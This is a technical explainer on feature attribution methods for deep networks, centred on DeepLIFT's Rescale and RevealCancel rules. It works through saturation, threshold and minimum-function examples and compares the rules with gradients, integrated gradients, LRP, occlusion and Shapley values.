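# The Rescale rule and DeepLIFT-style backpropagation attributions for deep networks

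## Attribution scores, gradients and references

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by giving every input feature (a pixel, a word, a DNA letter) a score, meant as that feature's share in the output. The output alone doesn't show which parts of the input were responsible for it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents one such method, DeepLIFT, short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures. DeepLIFT takes each unit's activation on the actual input, subtracts the unit's activation on a chosen reference input, and passes the differences backwards through the layers to the input features. The Rescale rule is the part of DeepLIFT that carries a difference across a nonlinearity.

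*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) formally defines the task for a network that takes features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and produces outputs $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$, usually one per class. Given a target output $c$, an attribution method assigns each feature $x_i$ a signed number $R_i$, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For an image, plotting these numbers in the shape of the picture produces the familiar red and blue heatmap.

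Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish it from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure alone. They also warn against reading attribution scores as causal effects, because doing so requires assumptions about how the data arose, and few users state them.

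### Units, logits and gradients

A typical unit in a network adds up its inputs with weights, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where the constant $b$ is the bias, and then applies a nonlinearity. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The ReLU's slope is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. Most of the problems that DeepLIFT is meant to fix come from the zero slope for negative $z$.

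At the far end, a classifier normally squeezes a raw class score into a probability. The raw score is the logit. With two classes the squeezing function is the sigmoid, so a logit $y$ gives the probability

$$\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y}},$$

and with more classes a softmax does the same job for all the logits together. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit and leaving the probability alone. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, and both features are 0 on the reference, where the probability is 0.5. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability goes to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole rise of 0.5. If $x_2$ is 100 as well, the probability has no room left to rise, the two features split the same 0.5, and the score of $x_1$ drops to 0.25. Its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases. For softmax outputs they add a correction: raising every class's logit by the same amount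 leaves all the probabilities where they were, so they subtract from a feature's contribution to one class its mean contribution over all classes.

The gradient is the oldest candidate for a score. For feature $i$ it is the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the change in the output per unit of change in $x_i$, for a vanishingly small change with everything else fixed. Backpropagation computes it for all features in a single backward pass, multiplying weights and slopes along every path from output to input and adding up the paths. Gradient×input multiplies the result by the feature's own value:

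$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

### Slope against contribution

Why multiply by the input at all? The product often gives a sharper picture, but Ancona and colleagues offer a better reason, with an example from investment. A linear model predicts the capital that two investments will yield in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar in $x_2$ adds nearly ten times as much to the capital as one in $x_1$. If an investor has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, the capital is 115,000 dollars, of which $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 and $x_2$ for 10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its total.) The gradient ranks $x_2$ first and gradient×input ranks $x_1$ first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes how the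 output would respond to a tiny change in the current investments, while gradient×input describes how much each investment contributed compared with having invested nothing.

Ancona and colleagues call gradient scores local and contribution scores global. These terms can confuse readers, because most of the literature, including Sarpong and Commey's title, uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an account of a whole model. Both scores in the investment example concern a single prediction, so both are local in the usual sense. "Reference-relative" is a clearer name for a score that measures contribution against a baseline. Gradients suit someone who wants to alter the input, for instance to find the smallest change that makes a classifier err, while explaining why the network produced a particular output usually requires a reference-relative score.

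In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so slope times distance gives the contribution exactly. A network with ReLUs has no such guarantee. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use about the smallest network that shows it:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient×input is also 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. This failure is called saturation.

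### The reference, completeness and integrated gradients

Saying that $x$ "produced the entire output" implies a comparison with $x = 0$. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people generally assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with a case in which the suspected cause was absent. The reference (or baseline) $\bar{x}$ is the input that represents this absence. For object recognition, they propose the black image, on which the prediction should be close to neutral. Gradient×input implicitly uses the all-zeros input as its reference.

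The choice of reference can change the scores even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the reference $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients (defined below) gives each feature ½. With the reference $(1, 0)$, the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide first what they want to measure differences against, and to average over several references for some inputs.

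Once there is a reference, there is also a total to distribute. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x}).$$

The DeepLIFT papers call this property summation-to-delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. In the one-ReLU network, there is only one feature and the output changes by 1, so the property requires that feature's attribution to be 1. With two or more features, it fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a method can satisfy it and still divide that sum absurdly among the features.

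Integrated gradients, or IG, is Sundararajan and colleagues' own method. It averages the gradient over the straight path from reference to input, then multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-ReLU network, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as completeness requires. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees completeness for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. The integral has to be approximated by a sum, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations in practice, while gradient×input takes one.

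### Layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output value and push it down through the layers, without any explicit reference. They call the quantity relevance. The output unit begins with relevance $f(x)$, and each unit $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied on the forward pass:

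$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$. If unit $k$ holds relevance 10 and its two inputs supplied 6 and −1, they receive 12 and −2. A unit's own relevance is the sum of what arrives from above. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the scores of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) add up to $f(x)$ itself, where IG's add up to a difference.

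Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation of this kind guarantees little. For example, one could divide $f(x)$ among the inputs of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. The total would be right, but every input would get the sign of the prediction, so evidence against the class would count as evidence for it. Their basic rule avoids this but becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero, so practical versions add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator.

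Occlusion needs no backward pass at all. It removes one feature, runs the network again, and records the drop:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}).$$

The subscript means that feature $i$ is set to 0 and the other features keep their values. On images, people often cover a whole patch with grey, and Ancona and colleagues found that the patch size changes the resulting map considerably. Each score directly measures something the network does, unlike the scores from most backward passes. But occlusion needs one forward pass per feature, and it can also fail under saturation. With two inputs, the small network becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion and the gradient both give each input a score of zero.

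### The Shapley value

Occlusion removes a feature while all the others are present. One could as well start from the reference and add the feature while all the others are absent, and in the two-input network that would give each input the full score of 1. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which one could add the features. Write $v(A)$ for the output when the features in the set $A$ have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. With two features there are two orders, and the first feature's score is

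$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

In the two-input network this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and the second input gets the same.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which also introduced DeepSHAP, shows that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: their total matches the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's effect or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are. The theorem assumes a definition of "missing", and much of the current argument about Shapley values is over which definition to use.

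It also doesn't make the other methods wrong. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. IG assigns the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value at every point of the path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, concede that a preference between the two answers is somewhat subjective. Their stronger objection is that the Shapley value takes too much computation. A 100×100 image has 10,000 features, and going through all 10,000! orders is infeasible.

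### Faithfulness

If two complete and reasonable methods disagree, it would be useful to test how well each method's scores match what the network does when its input or its parts change. This match is usually called faithfulness. It differs from plausibility, which is how well the scores match what a person expects. A heatmap that covers only the butterfly in an image looks convincing, but if the network relied partly on the leaf underneath, a faithful heatmap has to mark the leaf too.

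There is no agreed measure of attribution quality. Researchers delete the top-scoring features and measure how much the output falls, retrain the network without those features, or randomize its weights and check that the scores change. Sarpong and Commey report that these measures often correlate poorly, and that a method can rank first on one and last on another. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deletion may lower the output simply because an image with missing pixels resembles nothing in the training data.

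### DNA as an input

Much of the work on DeepLIFT concerns DNA. A DNA sequence enters the network as a grid with one column per position and four rows, or channels, for the letters A, C, G and T. Each column holds a 1 in the row of the letter present and 0 in the other three, so gradient×input can give a nonzero score only to that letter.

An all-zero reference is odd for DNA because it represents positions with no letter at all. Shrikumar and colleagues instead use as the reference either each letter's expected background frequency, in place of the ones and zeros, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

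Biologists hope to find motifs in the scores, which are short patterns to which particular regulatory proteins bind. The protein GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. If a network has learned to detect GATA1 sites, high scores should cluster on those letters. This can be checked directly with in silico mutagenesis, the DNA version of occlusion, which involves changing one letter of the input, running the network again and recording the change in output. Trying all three alternatives at each of 200 positions takes 600 extra forward passes. Saturation is a risk here too. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one is enough, mutating either copy alone may hardly change the output.

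### Where DeepLIFT came from

The method first appeared in *Not Just A Black Box*, a 2016 preprint by Shrikumar, Greenside, Shcherbina and Kundaje at Stanford. The preprint already included the reference, the summation-to-delta property and the backward pass. It gave rules for weighted sums, maximum operations, products of two units, and nonlinearities with one input. For these nonlinearities, the factor passed back is the output difference divided by the input difference.

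The preprint also contained a proof that deflated a competitor. In a network of ReLUs, LRP's basic rule comes down to gradient×input, provided the bias counts in the denominator. The denominator for an active unit $j$ is then simply its activation $a_j$. Going down two layers, from $k$ through $j$ to $i$, the relevance picks up the factor

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k},$$

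in which $a_j$ cancels. The top unit starts with relevance $a_k$, so that cancels too, and what remains is $a_i w_{ij} w_{jk}$, an activation times a gradient. An inactive ReLU passes nothing back under either method. For such networks, then, LRP in this form has the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

The preprint's experiments were limited. It shows side-by-side heatmaps for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 images in 200 classes. For DNA, the group trained a network to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. The network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the plotted scores, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, while gradient×input misses GATA. These are illustrations, and the preprint does not measure how often DeepLIFT has this advantage.

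Lundberg and Lee drew the first link to Shapley values later that year, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), where DeepLIFT's scores appear as Shapley-type values for a linearised version of the network. Shrikumar and colleagues took up the link in their 2017 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wrote that the preprint Lundberg and Lee had cited contained only the rules now called Linear and Rescale. The preprint's current text contains more, but its abstract refers readers to the 2017 paper, so it was revised after it was first posted, and its exact original contents are uncertain. The main novelty of the 2017 paper is RevealCancel, an alternative rule that treats the positive and negative parts of a difference separately at each nonlinearity, using the two-player Shapley formula with the two parts as players.

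## The Rescale rule worked through on three small networks

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes through a network and one backward pass. With the Rescale rule at the nonlinearities, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a reference input, run the network on it, and store the activation $\bar{u}$ of every unit $u$.
2. Run the network on the actual input and compute every unit's difference-from-reference, $\Delta u = u - \bar{u}$.
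3. Give every link between neighbouring units a multiplier. In a dense or convolutional layer the multiplier is the weight, $m = w$ (the Linear rule). At a nonlinearity that turns $x$ into $y$, it is the ratio $m = \Delta y / \Delta x$ (the Rescale rule), or the derivative if $\Delta x$ is close to zero.
4. Start at the target output with a multiplier of 1 and work backwards, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths that meet at the same unit.
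5. Multiply each input feature's multiplier by the feature's own difference. The product is its score.

The user chooses only the reference input, and the network computes the hidden units' reference activations from it. Step 4 is ordinary backpropagation with multipliers in place of slopes. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, takes advantage of this: it runs the input and the reference together as one double batch, then replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with the Rescale ratio.

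### Why the scores add up

A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference. If $C_{x \to t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT attributes to $\Delta x$, then

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to a partial derivative, taken over a finite difference instead of an infinitesimal one.

For a linear unit $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, subtracting the reference pass from the actual pass gives

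$$\Delta y = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i w_i \bar{x}_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta x_i.$$

The bias has the same value in both passes, so it cancels, leaving one term per input. The Linear rule defines that term as the input's contribution, so the multiplier is $w_i$.

The Rescale rule follows from requiring the contributions to $\Delta y$ to add up to $\Delta y$. A ReLU, sigmoid or tanh has a single input, so that input must receive all of $\Delta y$, which gives $m = \Delta y / \Delta x$. On a graph of the nonlinearity, this ratio is the slope of the line joining the reference point to the actual point, whereas the gradient is the slope of the tangent at the actual point.

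To get from neighbouring layers to the whole network, suppose that units $x_i$ feed units $y_j$, and that the target $t$ lies somewhere above. The chain rule for multipliers is

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

Suppose completeness already holds for the upper layer, so that $\sum_j m_{y_j \to t}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta t$. The Linear and Rescale rules both guarantee that $\sum_i m_{x_i \to y_j}\, \Delta x_i = \Delta y_j$ for every $j$. Then

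$$\sum_i m_{x_i \to t}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t} \sum_i m_{x_i \to y_j}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta t,$$

and completeness holds for the lower layer too. At the target itself it is trivial, because the multiplier there is 1. Repeating the step layer by layer carries it down to the input features.

The proof requires only that each local rule's contributions sum correctly. Any rule with that property, such as RevealCancel, could therefore replace Rescale at a nonlinearity without changing the total.

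In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues reach the same formula from a different starting point. They postulate that a unit inherits its contribution through the units it feeds, in proportion to its share of each one's difference:

$$C_{x \to t} = \sum_j \frac{C_{x \to y_j}}{\Delta y_j}\, C_{y_j \to t}.$$

Writing the last factor as $m_{y_j \to t}\, \Delta y_j$ cancels the $\Delta y_j$ in the denominator, and dividing by $\Delta x$ then gives the chain rule. In practice, the cancellation avoids dividing by a hidden unit's difference, which can be tiny, so the backward pass propagates multipliers and computes contributions only at the end.

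### When a difference is close to zero

The Rescale ratio still has $\Delta x$ in its denominator, so rounding error can distort it when a computer divides one almost-zero number by another. As $x$ approaches its reference value, the ratio tends to the derivative there, so an implementation can use the derivative instead. Captum does this when $|\Delta x|$ is below $10^{-10}$. For a ReLU, the exact ratio always lies between 0 and 1, because it is the slope of a line joining two points on the ReLU's graph, but rounding can still make the computed ratio inaccurate.

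When the difference in a unit's input is zero, the multiplier doesn't change the unit's own contribution, which is zero regardless, but it can change the contributions of the units below. Take a ReLU whose input is $z = x_1 - x_2$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 4 from the reference, so that $\Delta z = 0$. If the ReLU's multiplier is $m$, then $x_1$ contributes $4m$ to its output and $x_2$ contributes $-4m$. These sum to zero for every $m$, so completeness doesn't determine $m$, and using the derivative is a convention. The minimum network below has an input where the attributions depend entirely on this convention.

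### Saturation

The gradient and single-feature occlusion both gave every input of the network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ a score of zero. Let $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ be the ReLU's input and $h$ its output, so that $y = 1 - h$.

| Unit | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

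The path from $i_1$ to $y$ has three links. The weight into $z$ is −1, the ReLU's multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = \tfrac12$, and the weight from $h$ into $y$ is −1 again. The product is

$$(-1) \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = \tfrac12,$$

and since $\Delta i_1 = 1$, the score is 0.5. The second input has the same weights and the same difference, so it also gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to $\Delta y = 1$. The gradient follows the same path with the ReLU's slope at $z = -1$ in the middle, which is 0, and that one factor wipes out the product. (The 2017 paper prints the zero as $dy/dh$. It belongs to $h$ as a function of the inputs, while $y = 1 - h$ has slope −1 in $h$ everywhere.)

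Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that also discards negative backpropagated signals at each ReLU, fails here for a second reason. The signal reaching the ReLU is −1, so the method discards it. It would also do this at (0.2, 0.2), where nothing has saturated and the ordinary gradient works.

With unequal inputs, Rescale splits the total in proportion to how far each input moved $z$. At (3, 1) the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −3, so the multiplier is $(-1)/(-4) = \tfrac14$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The Shapley values are both 0.5, because either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1. Both attributions are complete, but Rescale gives more credit to the input that moved $z$ further, even though part of that movement falls where the output is already flat.

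A ReLU can also carry information when it is inactive on the input but active on the reference. In the preprint's example, two inputs are both −1, against a reference of 0, and a hidden ReLU's activation falls from 2 on the reference to 0. The output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is again zero, but DeepLIFT attributes one third of the 0.4 drop to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$.

Smooth nonlinearities also saturate, but less abruptly. When a sigmoid's input rises from 0 to 10, its slope at 10 is about 0.000045, while its Rescale multiplier is $(0.99995 - 0.5)/10$, or about 0.05, roughly 1,100 times larger. Shrikumar and colleagues thought this would matter most in recurrent networks, whose memory units use sigmoid and tanh gates that often operate near the ends of their range.

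### A threshold

The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 0 until $x$ exceeds 10. Raising $x$ from its reference value of 0 to 12 raises the ReLU's input from −10 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The multiplier is $2/12 = \tfrac16$, so the score of $x$ is $12 \cdot \tfrac16 = 2$, which is the whole output.

Gradient×input gives $x$ a score of 12, because the slope at 12 is 1. The output is only 2 because the bias contributes the other −10. A heatmap of the features leaves out the bias, so it would show a score six times as large as the output it is supposed to explain. The mismatch appears suddenly as $x$ crosses the threshold.

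| $x$ | Output | Gradient×input, score of $x$ | Rescale, score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Between the top two rows, the input changes by 0.02. The output and the Rescale score both change by 0.01, while gradient×input changes by 10.01.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same problem with this network. With the bias in its denominator, its basic rule reduces to gradient×input, so it assigns 12 to $x$ and leaves −10 with the bias. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe this as absorption, in which the bias term takes up part of the relevance at each layer and the scores that reach the input only approximate a breakdown of the prediction. They attribute DeepLIFT's exact breakdown to the cancellation of biases. Their R package, innsight,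 offers both methods.

Although the bias cancels and receives no score of its own, it still affects DeepLIFT scores because it sets where the threshold lies and so changes the ratio at the ReLU. Without the −10, the multiplier at $x = 12$ would be $12/12 = 1$, and Rescale would agree with gradient×input. More generally, according to the preprint, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation give similar results when all reference activations are zero, as happens with an all-zeros reference and no biases.

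The score also depends on the reference here. Any reference at or below 10 gives $x$ a score of 2, since the output at the reference is 0. A reference of 11 gives an output of 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to explain, so the score is 1.

### The minimum of two inputs

A network with one ReLU can compute the smaller of two non-negative numbers:

$$o = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2) = \min(i_1, i_2).$$

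At (5, 3) with reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input $z = i_1 - i_2$ and its output $h$ both go from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. $i_1$ reaches the output by two routes. The direct route has multiplier 1 and the route through the ReLU has multiplier $1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = -1$, so the multipliers cancel and $i_1$ scores 0. $i_2$ reaches the output only through the ReLU, with multiplier $(-1) \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = 1$, and scores 3.

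Integrated gradients also gives 0 and 3. The two methods agree because $z$ changes at a constant rate along the straight path from reference to input, so the average slope of the ReLU over the path equals $\Delta h / \Delta z$, the Rescale multiplier. The same reasoning applies to any network with one layer of nonlinearities and a linear output. It does not apply when there is a second nonlinear layer, because the inputs to that layer no longer change at a constant rate.

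Attributing 0 to $i_1$ and 3 to $i_2$ makes sense in one respect, because raising $i_1$ slightly from 5 doesn't change the output. But if $i_1$ had stayed at its reference value of 0, the output would have been 0 as well. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the calculation hides a dependency, since $i_2$ contributes −3 to the ReLU's output only because $i_1$ has raised the ReLU's input. If $i_1$ were 0, raising $i_2$ would leave the ReLU's output at 0.

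At (3, 5) the ReLU's input is −2, its output doesn't change from the reference, and the multiplier is 0, so now $i_1$ gets 3 and $i_2$ gets 0. The allocation switches abruptly, from scores of 3.99 and 0 at (3.99, 4) to 0 and 4 at (4.01, 4). Rescale avoided this kind of jump in the threshold network because the reference put that ReLU's input at −10, well away from the kink in its graph. Here the reference puts the ReLU's input at 0, on the kink, so the Rescale multiplier is a step function, like the gradient.

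At (4, 4) the difference in the ReLU's input is zero, so the rule has to use the derivative. Captum's code takes the ReLU's slope at exactly 0 to be 0, which gives $i_1$ a score of 4 and $i_2$ a score of 0, even though the function is symmetric in its inputs and the inputs are equal. A slope of ½ would have given each input a score of 2.

### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel changes what happens at the ReLU. Where Rescale sees only the net difference of 2, RevealCancel keeps the upward and downward pushes apart. For a linear unit with $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, collect the positive terms into $\Delta z^+$ and the negative terms into $\Delta z^-$. In the minimum network at (5, 3), $i_1$ pushes $z$ up by 5 and $i_2$ pushes it down by 3:

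$$\Delta z^+ = 5, \qquad \Delta z^- = -3.$$

The rule then measures the effect of each part on the output of the nonlinearity $f$, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and averages the two results. For the positive part,

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(\bar z + \Delta z^+) - f(\bar z)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(\bar z + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(\bar z + \Delta z^-)\big].$$

The formula for $\Delta h^-$ is the same with the signs exchanged. With $\bar z = 0$ and $f$ the ReLU, the numbers are

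$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(5) - f(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(2) - f(-3)\big] = \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 3.5,$$

$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac12\big[f(-3) - f(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(2) - f(5)\big] = 0 - \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = -1.5.$$

They add up to $\Delta h = 2$, so completeness still holds. Each part now has its own multiplier, $3.5/5 = 0.7$ for the positive part and $(-1.5)/(-3) = 0.5$ for the negative part. Rescale used 1 for both.

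The remaining steps use the Linear rule. The direct route still gives $i_1$ a contribution of 5. Through the ReLU, $i_1$ also contributes $5 \cdot 0.7 = 3.5$ to $h$. Since $h$ enters the output with weight −1, the total for $i_1$ is $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$. The second input contributes $-3 \cdot 0.5 = -1.5$ to $h$, which becomes 1.5 in the output. Each input therefore gets half of the output, which is also the Shapley answer. At every non-negative input, each score is half the minimum, so the jump at $i_1 = i_2$ is gone, and the point (4, 4) gives 2 and 2 without any convention about slopes.

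Keeping the positive and negative parts separate creates a small problem in the next layer. At (4, 4) the ReLU's output has $\Delta h^+ = 2$ and $\Delta h^- = -2$, so $\Delta h = 0$. In a linear layer, the sign of $w\,\Delta h$ normally determines whether a unit contributes to the positive or negative part of the output, but here $w\,\Delta h$ is zero. Setting the multiplier to zero would satisfy completeness, but both parts of $\Delta h$ would lose their scores. Shrikumar and colleagues instead use a multiplier of $0.5w$ for each of the next unit's two parts.

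RevealCancel is only partly a Shapley method. At each unit, it treats the positive terms as one player and the negative terms as the other, then divides each group's score among its terms proportionally, as Rescale does. In the saturation network, both inputs' terms have the same sign, so there is only one group and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. At (3, 1) it gives 0.75 and 0.25, while both Shapley values are 0.5.

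Captum's DeepLIFT class has only the Rescale rule. The innsight package lets users choose between Rescale, the default, and RevealCancel, but Koenen and Wright note that it falls back on Rescale when another layer separates the activation from its linear layer, for instance when batch normalisation sits between a convolution and its ReLU.

When a programmer writes the minimum as a single operation, Captum uses a special rule that averages over the two orders in which the inputs could arrive. At (5, 3), the rule's formula gives the inputs attributions of 1.5 and 1.5 for PyTorch's built-in minimum, whereas Captum gives them 0 and 3 when a ReLU computes the same function.

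### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel fixes the minimum network, so one might expect it to replace Rescale everywhere. Shrikumar and colleagues don't recommend that, and their reason concerns units that never fire. Suppose a ReLU with a threshold of 10 receives a positive push of 12 and a negative push of −8. Its input is 4, below the threshold, and its output is 0, as it was on the reference. The Rescale multiplier is $0/4 = 0$, and nothing below this unit gets any score through it. RevealCancel gives

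$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = 1, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 2) = -1,$$

because the positive push would have crossed the threshold if it had come alone. If the unit is a pattern detector and the pushes are chance resemblances to the pattern, these two scores are noise, and they will appear at every position where the detector almost fires. This is why, in one version of the method that they tested on DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues kept Rescale in the convolutional layers and used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

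Within a single unit, a useful cancellation can look identical to a noisy one. In the minimum network at (3, 5), the ReLU also stays at 0 while a positive and a negative contribution cancel. RevealCancel assigns them 1.5 and −1.5, and those values make the final scores equal. Neither Rescale nor RevealCancel distinguishes the two kinds of cancellation. Choosing Rescale for a layer means assuming that activity below the threshold is meaningless there, and only knowledge of what the layer does can justify that assumption.

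### Max operations

Many image and DNA networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring activations. A maximum has several inputs, so the Rescale rule doesn't cover it. The preprint gives the whole output difference to the unit that is largest on the actual input:

$$m_{x \to y} = \mathbf{1}\{x = y\}\, \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x},$$

where the first factor is 1 for the largest unit and 0 for the others. The rule fails if the largest unit hasn't changed. Let two units have activations 3 and 5 on the reference and 3 and 0 on the input. The maximum drops from 5 to 3, but the unit that now holds the maximum has a difference of zero. If one substitutes the derivative, that unit scores 0 and the drop of 2 disappears from the total.

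Captum avoids this by also checking which unit was largest on the reference. It assigns a rise in the maximum to the unit that is largest now, and a fall to the unit that was largest on the reference. In the example, the second unit gets a multiplier of $(-2)/(-5) = 0.4$ and a contribution of −2. This rule prevents division by zero, because the maximum can rise only if the unit that is largest now has risen, and fall only if the unit that used to be largest has fallen. Koenen and Wright describe the same mismatch between the two maxima, and innsight has an option to treat max pooling as average pooling on the backward pass, which spreads the score over the whole window. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed the best treatment of max operations as an open question.

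### Which output to explain

For a classifier, the backward pass can start from the probability or from the logit beneath it. Under the Rescale rule, starting from the probability adds a multiplier for the sigmoid, which is $0.5/100 = 0.005$ when the logit is 100 and $0.5/200 = 0.0025$ when it is 200. This is why, in Shrikumar and colleagues' two-feature example, a feature's score for the probability halved once the second feature also reached 100.

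Every path to every feature passes through that one multiplier. Scores for the probability are therefore the logit scores times a single positive number, so a heatmap for one input has the same pattern with either target. But using the probability distorts comparisons between inputs and averages over a data set, because the number differs from input to input and is smallest where the network is most confident. A regression network with a linear output has no logit and probability to choose between, so the target is the output itself.

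A softmax is harder, because each probability depends on all the logits. Suppose there are two classes, with both logits at 0 on the reference and at 0 and 4 on the input. The first class's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.018 although its own logit hasn't moved. The Rescale rule assumes a nonlinearity with one input, and a ratio of the probability's change to its own logit's change would divide by zero here. Scoring the logits avoids the problem but leaves the competition between classes out of account. A feature that raises every logit by 5 would score 5 for every class, though no probability moves. Hence the subtraction of the mean over the $n$ classes:

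$$C'_{x \to y_c} = C_{x \to y_c} - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{x \to y_k}.$$

If a feature contributes 10, 6 and 2 to three logits, subtracting the mean of 6 gives corrected scores of 4, 0 and −4. The feature raises the first logit by more than the average and the second by exactly the average, so the second class's corrected score is 0 even though the raw contribution was 6. The corrected scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the average change over all logits. The correction doesn't change the difference between a feature's scores for two classes, so it isn't needed when comparing only two classes.

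The preprint applies the correction to the weights before any scoring. For each unit that feeds the logits, it subtracts the mean of the unit's weights into all the logits from each of those weights. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, and doing it once corrects the scores for every later input.

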